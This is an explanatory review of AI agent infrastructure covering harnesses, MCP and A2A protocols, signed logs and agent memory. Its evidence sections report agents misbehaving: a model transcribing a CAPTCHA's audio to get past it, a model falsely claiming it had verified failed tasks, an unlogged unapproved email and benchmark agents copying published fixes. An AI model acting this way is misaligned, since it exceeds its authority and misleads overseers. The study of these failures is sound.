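# Tools, memory and verifiable actions: the infrastructure of AI agents

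## How an AI agent acts, and what counts as evidence about it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, the result comes back to the model as text, and the model chooses again, until it judges the task finished or something stops it. Unlike a chatbot on its own, which can only answer, an agent can edit a file, send an email, pay an invoice or move a robot arm. Much depends on the harness, the software around the model that presents the available tools, supplies stored information, enforces limits and writes logs. People often merge three questions about an agent: whether it can act at all, whether it acts reliably, and whether anyone else can check what it did. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviewed research up to the end of August 2026 and found much better evidence on the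 first question than on the other two.

Suppose a biologist asks an agent to measure how much protein a set of samples contains. A standard method is the BCA assay, which uses a reagent that turns purple when protein is present and absorbs more light at 562 nanometres when there is more protein. Opentrons, a maker of laboratory robots, describes a procedure in which the researcher puts samples and reagent into the wells of a 96-well plate, incubates the plate, often at 37 °C for 30 minutes, and reads the absorbance of each well. Samples of known concentration go through the same steps to produce a standard curve, which converts absorbance into an amount of protein.

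The model cannot move any liquid itself. The harness assembles a prompt from the biologist's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. Each tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and values that a call may contain. The model then replies either with a message to the user or with a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments, such as dispensing 25 microlitres into well A1. The harness checks the call and passes it to the software that controls the pipetting robot, perhaps through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI applications to tools on separate servers. When a result comes back, the harness appends it to the prompt and queries the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, where a single user request can lead to hundreds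 of tool calls. The cycle stops when the model replies with a message and no tool call. The agent then treats the work as complete, although the plate may not contain what the biologist requested.

Every call and result lengthens the prompt, and each model has a context window, a limit on the text it can take into account at once. Codex, the agent Bolin describes, replaces the history with a shorter version once its length passes a threshold. Anything the agent will need next week, such as the plate layout or the pipetting speed that worked, has to be stored outside the model in durable memory. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, includes memory in the loop: observe the environment, retrieve what is relevant, propose an action, validate it, execute it, update the memory. Validation comes before execution because some actions are hard to undo. A wrong transfer, for example, can use up the last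 of a sample. The harness logs the calls, the robot's controller logs its movements and the plate reader saves its measurements, so one assay leaves several records, each made by a different system.

An AI agent has more trouble observing a laboratory than a folder of files. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) describes a trial of this assay at the biotechnology company Genentech. The model Claude mistook errors caused by bubbles for software failures, and its first response created more foam.

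The loop is a few years old. *ReAct* (2022) interleaved a model's written reasoning with actions and their results. In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues trained a model to decide which tools to call, when to call them and what arguments to pass.

### Model, harness, environment and delegator

Zhu and Cai write the system as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, and H is the harness, which includes prompts, memory, tool schemas, retry rules and the handling of credentials. E is the environment, which determines what the agent can observe, which actions are possible and what follows from them. In the assay, E is the robot, the plate and the samples, including the foam. U is the person or institution that sets the goal and supplies the authority to pursue it. A technician who clicks "approve" may act for U without being U. Zhu and Cai deliberately leave out people like a colleague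 whose samples share the plate, because such people can suffer the consequences without having delegated anything.

Published scores are usually reported with the name of the model but no description of the rest of the agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming problems under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, which the model's developer, Anthropic, sells. A reader who sees only one of those figures will take it for a property of the model.

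Changing the harness can also alter how two models compare. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 66 configurations of model, harness and benchmark in *Finding the Right Fit*. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 36 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 31 when both ran in a harness called OpenHands. In a sparer harness called PI, Claude completed 19 and GPT 38. One cause is that PI puts no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs returns nothing and the run stalls until the deadline. GPT set its own limits on more than half of its commands in PI. Another model, Kimi K3, hit the same hang in an image-editing task under two harnesses. Under PI, it received no signal and failed. The other harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout, after which Kimi worked out the fault and passed.

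Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, but outcomes can change when the same run is repeated. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three harnesses on software repairs, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness. The clear effects were limited to particular pairings of model and harness. The OpenCode harness trailed its two rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 with another. Given how much identical runs vary, Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be chance, while the nineteen-task gap in PI is hard to explain that way. We can be fairly confident that the two models respond differently to a change of harness, but less confident about which is better in OpenHands.

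On average, the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that, across benchmarks, model effects span a range 5.2 times as wide as harness effects. But that estimate gives each harness a single average effect, so a harness that helps one model and hampers another will appear to have almost no effect. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also notes that opposite deviations cancel in aggregate scores. The average can therefore guide a general choice between models, but a particular pairing of model and harness needs its own test.

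The environment can also affect an agent's score. In early runs by Liu and Han, agents had web access and, in 71% of trials with two model families, fetched the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

Some of what shapes an agent's behavior lies outside both its model and its harness. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) define agent infrastructure as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that mediate and influence their interactions with the world. They compare it to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which make driving safer by changing the road rather than training the driver. They want such infrastructure to attribute actions to particular agents or users, to shape how agents interact with others, and to detect and remedy harm, for instance by reversing a mistaken change. The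 definition excludes memory systems and computing power because an agent needs them to run. Where a log is kept matters when it is used as evidence, because a log inside the harness is the operator's own account of its agent, while a log at a bank or mail gateway can come from someone else.

### Authorised, requested, carried out, effective

Take one step of the assay, dispensing reagent into the third column of the plate. Four separate claims are possible about it:

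| Claim | Evidence for it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with authority permitted the step | An approval that names the operation and its limits | The approver may have misunderstood it |
| The model requested the step | The tool call in the harness's log | The harness may have blocked the call |
| The robot carried the step out | The robot controller's own log | The pipette may have drawn up foam |
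| The step had the intended effect | An independent measurement of the wells | The measuring instrument may be faulty |

An agent can request an action that is never carried out. In one test episode in *AgentEval* (2026), an agent working for a caller named alice had to resolve a support ticket. Its first request named the wrong party as resolver, and a permission check blocked it. The second request named alice, and the ticket closed. Checking only the final state would miss the blocked attempt, but counting every request as a completed action would mean reporting a violation that never happened.

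An action can also succeed without clear authority. In one task used by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep automated visitors out. Under three harnesses, the model stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of those runs ended there and scored zero. In the third, the harness sent two automatic messages to continue. The model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test, passed it and earned full marks for the task. The score depended on the result, regardless of whether anyone would have permitted the method.

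An agent's closing message is weak evidence of what its actions achieved. Li and colleagues examined 45 tasks that Kimi K3 had failed under one harness. The model finished 35 of them with a report, and each time it wrote that it had verified every requirement. It had no access to the grader's criteria, so it had built its own checks and passed those.

### Hashes and signatures

Two cryptographic tools help outsiders check records of authority, requests and execution. The first, a hash, is a short value computed from data, and it changes if the data change. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters, beginning 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". If the laboratory publishes the hash of its results file, anyone who receives the file later can recompute the hash and check whether even one digit has changed.

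Unlike a hash, a digital signature carries information about who made it. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Suppose the head of the laboratory signs "dispense at most 20 millilitres of reagent today". The robot's control software checks the signature against the public key. If someone changes 20 to 200, the check fails, and nobody without the secret key can make a new signature that passes. Mandates, which state what a user has authorised, and receipts, which record outcomes, both depend on digital signatures.

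Logs often combine hashes and signatures. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so a later edit breaks the chain. An operator who has the whole log and the signing key can still rebuild the chain after an edit, unless an outsider already has a copy of an earlier hash.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's policy itself requires prior approval, on a server separate from the agent, for each email with an attachment. For one email, three records agree. The authorisation server logged a person's approval of the recipient and the attachment's hash, the agent's log cites that approval, and the mail gateway delivered a file with the same hash four seconds later. For another email, the agent's log holds only a confirmation from its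 chat window. The gateway delivered this email too, but the server has no approval for it, so sending it broke the policy even if somebody did click "confirm". The case also includes a log that passes every cryptographic check but lists three emails, while the gateway shows four from the same account.

Signing a log cannot show that nothing was left out of it, and Zhao gives a short proof. An agent that sent only the emails in its log would leave the same log as one that also sent an unapproved email and never logged it. A rule based only on the log must give the same verdict in both cases, so it cannot establish that every email had approval. The firm's claim is easier to refute, because one authenticated email with no match in a complete record of approvals is enough. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted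 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. *CATP* (2026), a design for signed authorisation receipts, similarly acknowledges that a receipt cannot independently prove that the host computer was honest or did things in the order recorded.

Signatures are less help still with effects. A plate reader can sign a false reading caused by bubbles as easily as a true one.

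### What each kind of evidence can show

A protocol's specification is the best source for which messages the protocol permits and what it requires of programs that implement it. It is not evidence of whether those programs comply, how many people use them, or whether tasks succeed.

Benchmarks measure an agent's success, in a stated configuration, on tasks that researchers can reset and grade. They mostly leave out live accounts, changing websites and other people affected by an agent's actions. Even on the tasks they cover, a score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Zhao reran a benchmark for spotting agents with more privileges than their task requires. A combination of five detection rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly more than the 0.601 scored by flagging every agent.

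Many attack experiments test prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in a web page or document and wrongly follows it as an instruction. One successful attack establishes that a given configuration is vulnerable, but a hundred failed attacks are much weaker evidence that it is safe, because attackers can rewrite their text and the tester can try only so many versions. Zhu and Cai add that results should include how well the agent still does its ordinary work, since a defence can lower the attack success rate by refusing harmless requests.

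Agents in everyday use work with real credentials and their actions have real consequences, which is not true in most tests. However, field reports usually omit how many tasks agents attempted, so an incident shows that a failure can happen but not how often it does. A lack of public reports about some kind of failure is also poor evidence that it is rare.

Trials on equipment show only whether a configuration worked on that apparatus with those experts standing by. Anthropic, which announced the Genentech trial and whose model was being tested, states that the researchers there had to guide Claude to see the foam as a physical fault. A handful of such demonstrations are too few to show how often rare accidents would occur, or whether the same agent could run another laboratory's machines unattended at night.

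## What the tool protocols specify

Before a model can ask a robot or a heater to do anything, the harness has to tell it which requests are possible. Under MCP, a tool's definition consists mainly of a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema for the arguments. The schema follows JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing data in JSON, the text format that most web services use. Suppose the biologist's laboratory has a heating block, and the block's server offers this tool:

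```json
{
  "name": "set_temperature",
  "description": "Set the heating block's target, in degrees Celsius.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "celsius": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 4, "maximum": 95}
    },
    "required": ["celsius"]
  }
}
```

The model reads the whole definition as text, but other software can enforce only the schema. The unit appears only in the description, because an integer in JSON Schema has no unit. If the model sends 77, the Fahrenheit equivalent of 25 °C, instead of 25, the value is still within range and the schema check will not catch the mistake.

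The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) also lets servers provide a schema for a tool's results and add annotations about its behaviour, such as that it only reads data. The server's developer writes these annotations, so clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server.

### Constrained decoding

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If nothing restricts its choice of tokens, it will occasionally omit a bracket or write "eighty" where digits are required.

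Constrained decoding prevents this. Software turns the schema into a grammar, keeps track of how far the output has got through that grammar, and excludes every token that could not lead to a valid call. If A is the set of tokens allowed at some step and p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the decoder samples from

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summing over all u in A, when t is in A, and p′(t) = 0 otherwise.

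In the heater call, once the model has written the field name and the colon, the next token cannot be a letter. If the grammar includes the range, after a 9 the model can only add a digit from 0 to 5 or end the number. Some decoders enforce only part of JSON Schema and ignore numerical limits, which is one reason MCP requires servers to validate every input.

Putting the range in the grammar can turn an error that the server would have caught into a call that it accepts. Suppose the model gives 120 a probability of 0.6, 80 a probability of 0.3 and 37 a probability of 0.1, each as a single token. Without constraints, the most likely call uses 120, and the server rejects it and returns an error message to the model. With the range in the grammar, 120 is excluded and the probability of 80 rises to 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75.

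### A valid call that ruins the sample

Say the biologist wants an enzyme kept at 37 °C, but the agent works from the wrong page of a procedure and sends 80, a common temperature for deactivating enzymes. The call is valid because 80 is a whole number between 4 and 95. The heater warms to 80 °C, and the server correctly reports success. Most mammalian enzymes unfold at that temperature and stop working, usually permanently.

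The 95 °C maximum protects the heater rather than the sample, but lowering it would not help much, because the same block may have to reach 95 °C to separate strands of DNA. The developer could offer a second tool for protein samples with a limit of 40 °C. Or the schema could require the type of sample and apply a lower limit to proteins, since input schemas can now use all of JSON Schema, including conditional rules, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog for July 2026. Either change would stop this call unless the agent labels the enzyme as DNA, and each new tool or rule gives the model more to read.

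The call for 80 produces no error, but if the agent had sent 120, the server could have returned a "tool execution error", an ordinary result with an error flag and a message such as "must be between 4 and 95". MCP separates these from protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, because a model can often correct a tool execution error but is less likely to fix a protocol error.

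### MCP after the July 2026 revision

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers built MCP in 2024, and Anthropic released it as open source that November. The AI application contains a client, which sends requests to servers that offer tools. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explains that the original design suited a desktop application talking to a program on the same computer over a connection that stayed open. It worked badly for companies that ran many copies of a server behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. The client and server first had to exchange versions and capabilities in a handshake. The server then issued a session identifier, which tied the client to that copy of the server unless the operator gave all the copies a shared store.

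The revision of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake and the session. Every request now contains what a server needs to process it, so any copy can answer. The heater call, somewhat shortened, looks like this:

```text
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: set_temperature
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "set_temperature",
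   "arguments": {"celsius": 80},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
     "traceparent": "00-0af7...-01"}}}
```

The lines at the top are HTTP headers, which repeat the method and the tool's name so that a gateway between client and server can route or block the call without reading the body. The server must reject a request if its headers and body do not match. A server can also tell the client to copy certain arguments into headers. The laboratory's gateway could then refuse any temperature above 40 on days when only proteins are in the block. Whole numbers, text and true-or-false values can be copied this way, but decimals cannot.

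The `_meta` part holds information that the handshake used to establish. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every request to state the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a server must reject a request that omits either. The sample request in the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) has neither in its `_meta`, so a server that follows the specification would have to reject it as printed. The release candidate, which the Model Context Protocol maintainers published in May, is also unreliable on details. It spelled one result type "inputRequired", while the final text has "input_required", and a client must treat any result type it does not recognise as invalid.

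A client can still ask for a server's capabilities first, but it no longer has to. It can also request the list of tools, and the response specifies how long the client may reuse that list. The list can depend on the caller's credentials but not on earlier requests over the same connection. For example, a server may show a visiting student fewer tools than it shows the head of the laboratory.

### Handles, questions and long jobs

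Many jobs still need a server to remember something between calls. In the specification's shopping basket example, a tool called `create_basket` returns an identifier, "bsk_a1b2c3", and the model includes it as an ordinary argument when it calls `add_item`. The server stores the basket's contents and looks them up by this identifier.

The maintainers argue that explicit handles are often better than hidden sessions, because the model can see them and pass them from one tool to another. That seems right for a job that involves several servers. But the model can also confuse two handles, or lose one when the harness shortens its history. If a call uses an unknown or expired handle, the server should therefore return an error that identifies the problem, so that the model can create a new one. If users log in, the server should also check at every call that the user is allowed to use the handle.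 Otherwise anyone who learned the handle could take over the basket.

Sometimes a server needs an answer from the user halfway through a call. The heater's server might want confirmation before it goes above 60 °C. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The client sends the call, and the server replies that it needs input. The reply contains the question and, if the server wants, a block of text called `requestState` that records where it had got to.
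2. The client obtains an answer from the user or another source.
3. The client sends the original call again under a new number, with the answer and an exact copy of `requestState`.
4. The server, or any other copy of it, reconstructs the situation from the message and carries on.

Previously, the server had to hold a connection open while the user decided. The release announcement quotes Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase. Supabase's MCP server already ran without sessions and could not easily ask users such questions. Parameshwaran plans to use the new method to have users confirm the cost of a new project or approve a query that would delete data.

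Because `requestState` passes through the client, a malicious client could alter it. A server that relies on it for decisions about access must protect it cryptographically, and should include in it the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request. Someone could still send the same approved state twice before it expires, so a server that must act only once has to keep its own record. An "accept" response also doesn't prove that a person saw the question. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but it leaves the user interface to the application.

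The revision also removed a method of resuming broken connections. If a connection fails before the response arrives, the client must send the request again as a new one. This is harmless for the heater, because setting 37 °C twice has the same effect as setting it once. Engineers call such an action idempotent. A command to dispense 25 microlitres is not idempotent. If the robot had already carried out the first request, the well gets 50 microlitres. The US National Security Agency warned in its May security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), that MCP does not enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it. The July changelog lists nothing that would change this.

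Incubating a plate for 30 minutes takes too long for an ordinary call. *Tasks*, an optional extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lets a server reply at once with a task identifier, a status and a suggested interval for checking back. The client then checks the status at intervals, and should save the identifier so that it can continue after a crash. A client announces that it supports tasks, but the server decides which calls become tasks. The experimental version of November 2025 required client and server to check for support at several levels. A single flag is now enough, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which has hosted MCP since December 2025.

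Two of the extension's rules could easily mislead a laboratory. A task can be "completed" even if the tool call returned an error, because the extension reserves "failed" for protocol errors. A program that checks only the status could therefore record a failed incubation as finished. The server must also acknowledge a request to cancel a task but doesn't have to stop the work, which may still run to the end, so cancelling is unsuitable as an emergency stop for a heater.

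### Tracing, authorisation and the retirement of old features

The `traceparent` field in the heater call is a trace identifier. If each program passes it on, an engineer can later combine the records of the AI application, the MCP server and whatever the server called into one sequence. Several products already did this before the July revision, which standardized the field names so that records from different products match. The identifier helps engineers find faults, but it proves little to an outsider because a program can write any identifier. The optional fields in which clients and servers give their names also prove little. The protocol does not verify them, and the specification advises against relying on them for security.

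MCP uses OAuth for authorisation, the standard that lets users allow one program to act in another service without giving it their password. The changes in July mostly close gaps that arise when one client deals with many servers. For instance, a client could receive a login code from one authorisation server and be tricked into sending it to another. Authorisation servers should now include their names in their replies, and a client must check the name, if there is one, before it uses the code. It must also keep the credentials from each authorisation server separate. Under the specification, servers reached over HTTP "should" follow the authorisation rules, which is weaker than "must", so the changes help only those who adopt them.

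A larger gap remains in authorisation. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap of August 2026, it is still designed for a person who approves access in a browser. This does not suit an agent that runs in a data centre overnight, or one that hands part of its job to a second agent with narrower permissions. The maintainers have made agent identity a priority for coming versions.

The revision also introduced a rule that a feature must be deprecated for at least twelve months before it is removed. The first features covered include Roots, which lets a client tell servers which folders to work in, and Sampling, which lets a server ask the client's model to write something for it. Both still work and cannot be removed before 28 July 2027. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, plan the next versions for 30 March and 28 September 2027, so the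 September version is the first that could drop them. The rule did not protect sessions or the handshake, which the same revision removed outright.

The July text was still the current specification in early December 2026. The additions since July are betas. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists Skills over MCP in October and Events in November.

### Exchanging tasks between agents

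Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for giving work to another agent. Google introduced it in 2025, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. An A2A client describes what it wants in a message, whereas an MCP client calls a particular operation and supplies its arguments. The A2A client does not need to know which model or tools the other agent uses.

Suppose the biologist's agent has to order an analysis of a sample from a sequencing company. Under A2A 1.0, it first reads the company's agent card, a JSON document that lists the skills, network addresses and login methods of the company's agent, and that the company can sign. The biologist's agent then sends a message, which may contain text, files or structured data. The company's agent either answers directly or opens a task with its own identifier. The task can pause while the company's agent waits for more information or a login, and it ends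 as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Any results come back as "artifacts", such as a file of sequences. The biologist's agent can poll for updates, keep a stream open to receive them or give an address where the company's agent can send them. A finished task cannot restart, so a follow-up request opens a new task, which can share a context identifier with the old one.

"Rejected" has no counterpart in MCP's Tasks extension, but it makes sense here because the company's agent may decline the job. A more important difference is that a skill on an agent card has a description and examples but no schema for its arguments. The client therefore cannot check in advance that its request is well formed, and the company's agent has to interpret what the biologist's agent meant. The advantage is that the two agents can settle details that neither developer foresaw. Zhu and Cai conclude that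 MCP and A2A both make systems easier to connect but do not establish that delegating to them is safe. A valid signature on the card shows who published the list of skills but does not show that the agent can perform them well.

### Code, command lines and screens

Typed calls like those in MCP are only one way for a model to act. Their main advantage, according to Zhu and Cai, is that the service can identify the caller, check the arguments against a schema and record the request before executing it.

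Typed calls are clumsy when a job has many small steps. If an agent has to average the 96 absorbance readings from the protein assay, leaving out the wells with bubbles, typed calls bring every reading into the prompt. An agent that can write code needs only one short program to fetch the readings, filter them and print the average. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a general shift in agent design from JSON calls to code as the form of action. However, code is harder to check in advance than a short list of arguments, because in general nobody can tell everything a program will do without running it. Harnesses therefore usually run such code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and networks. The two methods also work well together. If the program calls `set_temperature` in a loop, the heater's server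 still rejects 120 every time.

A command line falls in between. A command like `heater set 80` names an operation and an argument, much like a typed call, and the heater program can check the value. But the shell that runs it can also run any other program installed on the computer, often with all the permissions of the user's account. The output is usually plain text with no schema.

Some instruments come with software that has a graphical interface but no interface for other programs. An agent can operate this software by reading screenshots and sending mouse clicks and keystrokes. Arunkumar and colleagues report that early agents of this kind had trouble with web pages. Ads and pop-ups distracted one called WebVoyager, and another, SeeAct, invented coordinates for small buttons. Models have since become far better at this, but a request to click still shows little about what the click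 will do. A request to click at a point 412 pixels across and 230 down looks the same whether the button there is "Save" or "Delete", so the harness has to interpret the screen before it can apply a rule. For this reason, Zhu and Cai suggest that a narrow coding agent, with tests and a record of every change, may be easier to verify than a stronger model that works through a screen.

### Whether a separate tool protocol is necessary

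Some developers doubted that agents needed MCP, since models can use the command-line programs that people already have. *MCPはなぜ復権したのか* (Hiraoku, 2026), a Japanese blog post on why MCP regained support, explains their reasoning. An agent can read a command's help text when needed, chain several commands and trim the output before the model sees it. A person can rerun the same command to see what happened. Early MCP applications, by contrast, often loaded every tool definition and whole sets of search results into the context window, and developers also had to deal with handshakes and sessions.

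MCP's maintainers concede part of this. According to their roadmap, when a model is connected to a server with a hundred tools, the whole list takes up space in its context before the user asks anything, and the model tends to choose tools less well as the list grows. The maintainers have begun work on a way for servers to reveal their tools gradually.

Hiraoku replies that most of the complaints concerned early implementations or the old version of the protocol. An application can load a tool's definition only when it is needed, and can use code to filter results before they reach the model. The July revision removed the sessions. Hiraoku also notes that agents are moving from personal computers to the cloud. On a developer's laptop the programs are already installed and the user is logged in, but in the cloud somebody has to install and update the programs wherever an agent runs. A remote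 MCP server leaves that work to the company that provides the service.

The point about the cloud is more persuasive. Loading definitions on demand and filtering results with code both happen in the AI application, which could do the same with other interfaces, so they answer an objection to MCP but don't give a reason to choose it. A company could also put its programs on a server without MCP, as an ordinary web service with a published schema. The roadmap describes a remote MCP server as "no different from any other HTTP workload". MCP adds shared conventions for listing tools, granting access and asking the user a question, so that a client can use a new server without a custom connector. Arunkumar and colleagues mention another benefit, which is that an organisation can keep a list of permitted tools and a log of calls at a single boundary. A coding agent on a laptop that works with a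 few familiar programs can do without MCP, but a hospital that connects its agents to twenty outside services would otherwise have to build and maintain twenty connectors.

### What conformance leaves open

MCP has a suite of conformance tests, and since the July revision, a proposed change to the standard cannot become final until the suite includes a matching test. These tests can show that a program sends and accepts the right messages, but not that its operator is honest. The specification requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but a client cannot check whether they do. A server can also change after a user approves it. The NSA warned that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without asking for consent again, which malicious tools can exploit.

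Permissions can be far too broad without breaking any rule of the protocol. The NSA gives the example of an MCP server for GitHub, a site where developers store code. Users gave its tools blanket permission to act for them, which let the tools read and write in all of a user's repositories, private and public. A compromised tool could copy private code into a public repository. Each call could be valid, because the protocol carries whatever permission the user has granted and does not determine the minimum the task needs.

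Results have the same weakness as arguments. If a tool has an output schema, the server must return data that fit it, and the client should check that they do. A schema can require the heater's reply to contain a temperature between 4 and 95, but a server that returns 37 without reading its sensor still meets that requirement.

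## How agents keep memory and resume interrupted work

An agent can use information from an earlier session only if its harness saves that information and puts it back into the prompt. Developers call nearly everything saved this way "memory", but it includes several kinds of information that need different treatment.

### What "memory" refers to

In the protein assay, the agent might depend on all of these:

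| Kind | Example | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Today's messages, tool calls and results | Grows until the harness shortens it |
| Past events | Foam formed in column 3 on 10 November | Stays as written |
| Facts | The reagent goes in at 25 microlitres per second | A newer value replaces it |
| Procedures | How to prime the pump before a run | Improves as lessons from several runs accumulate |
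| State of an unfinished task | Columns 1 to 6 are done, column 7 is next | Advances with each step |
| Permission to act | The agent may dispense 20 millilitres today | Only someone with authority can change it |

The first four rows correspond to working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory. This division comes from cognitive psychology, and *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes it as a default taxonomy for agents. The fifth kind is often stored separately. LangChain, which develops the agent framework LangGraph, says that the framework's "checkpointer" saves the state of one conversation or task, while its "store" holds information that later conversations or tasks may need.

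Storing every kind of memory in one search index can keep an agent from finding what it needs. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, give the example of a coding agent whose user once told it to always target Java 11. After a week of long tool outputs, searches return those outputs instead of the one-line preference, although it is still in the index.

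Permission differs in kind from the other five because it depends on the person who gave it. If a stored fact or event is inaccurate, the agent can often correct it by looking again. But the sentence "the head of the laboratory allows 200 millilitres" in an agent's memory is at best a report of a permission. The head may since have withdrawn the permission, or the agent may have written the sentence after misreading an email. If an agent could extend its authority by editing its memory, it would have no real limits. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, accordingly place permissions in the configuration of the harness and treat memory separately. The distinction also matters after a failure, since Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, write that the actions an interrupted program completed are "evidence of what was done but not a permission".

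### Writing, retrieving, updating and deleting

Surveys divide the work of a memory system in similar ways. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a loop of writing, managing and reading, while *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes formation, evolution and retrieval. Suppose the biologist's agent recorded in October that the reagent goes in at 50 microlitres per second. On 10 November a run produces foam, and the biologist tells the agent to use 25 for this reagent from now on.

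A model usually saves a new fact by extracting a short statement from the conversation, because the full log is too long to search well. Jayaram and colleagues' memory system, Altk-evolve, puts a short summary in the search index with a pointer to the full original, which is stored elsewhere. The original matters because extraction can drop a condition. For example, "Dispense at 25 for this reagent" might be shortened to "Dispense at 25", which would apply to every reagent.

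To retrieve it later, many systems use vector similarity. A model converts each stored text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It does the same with the query, and the software ranks the stored texts by

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|),

where q is the query's vector and m the vector of a stored text. The highest-ranking few go into the prompt. The sentence with 50 and the sentence with 25 are nearly identical, so both score about equally against "How fast should I dispense the reagent?" The formula contains nothing about which is newer.

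An agent should therefore update its memory when a new fact arrives, rather than waiting until retrieval. Jayaram and colleagues argue that a memory that only adds entries fills up with duplicates and contradictions. They want the software to compare each candidate entry with existing ones and decide whether to add it, merge it, use it to replace an older one, set it aside for review or reject it.

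Deleting a memory entry can mean that the agent stops using it or that the software erases it. It is enough for the agent to stop using an outdated pipetting speed. But if an entry names a patient who gave a sample and wants their name removed, the software has to erase the entry, the original text it summarizes, and any checkpoint or later summary that repeats the name.

### How the main designs handle a changed fact

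The oldest way to handle a full context window is to summarize the older history. Each new summary condenses the previous one along with newer messages. If a pipetting speed changes, whether the new value replaces the old one depends on how the model words the summary. It may keep both numbers without dates, or lose the reason for the change, and these mistakes carry over into later summaries.

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) gave the model more control over its memory, at a time when many context windows held only a few thousand tokens. It borrowed paging from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk. When the context was, for example, 70% full, the harness warned the model, which could then call functions to save important details. At the limit, the harness replaced perhaps half the messages with a summary but kept the originals in a database that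 the model could search. A small block of text for key facts stayed in the context. When a fact changed, the model had to call a function to replace it in that block, or the old version would stay in the prompt. After the replacement, the next prompt contained only the new version, though the old messages remained in the database.

Systems that search by vector similarity can have a model check each new fact for conflicts as it arrives. *GASim* (2026), a paper on social simulation, describes one such system, Mem0, in which a model compares the new fact with similar records and chooses to add, update, delete or do nothing. An update would change 50 to 25. If someone later asks why the October runs used 50, the updated record no longer contains the answer.

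Zep, a commercial memory service, keeps both values with dates. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph whose nodes are things such as the reagent and the pump, and whose links are facts. Each fact can have four timestamps, which record when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system added it and when the system marked it as out of date. If a model finds that a new fact contradicts an old one, the system records that the old fact stopped being true when the new one became true.

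The two timelines are useful when news arrives late. Suppose the biologist changed the speed on 10 November but told the agent only on the 12th. The graph would show that 50 stopped being correct on the 10th and that the agent could not have known this on the 11th. It also keeps the original messages, so someone can trace a fact to its source. But Zep always prioritizes newer information, so a careless remark can displace a correct fact. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) objects that Zep ignores time when it retrieves memories. This is fair criticism of the ranking, but Rasmussen and colleagues include each fact's dates in the text they return, so the model can still tell which speed is current.

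Plain files are simpler. Coding agents read project instructions from files with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The biologist could change 50 to 25 in a text editor and see exactly what the agent will read, and version control would preserve the old line. But a long file takes up context, and two files can disagree. Jayaram and colleagues point out that developers who use several coding agents on the same project often have their preferences scattered across several files.

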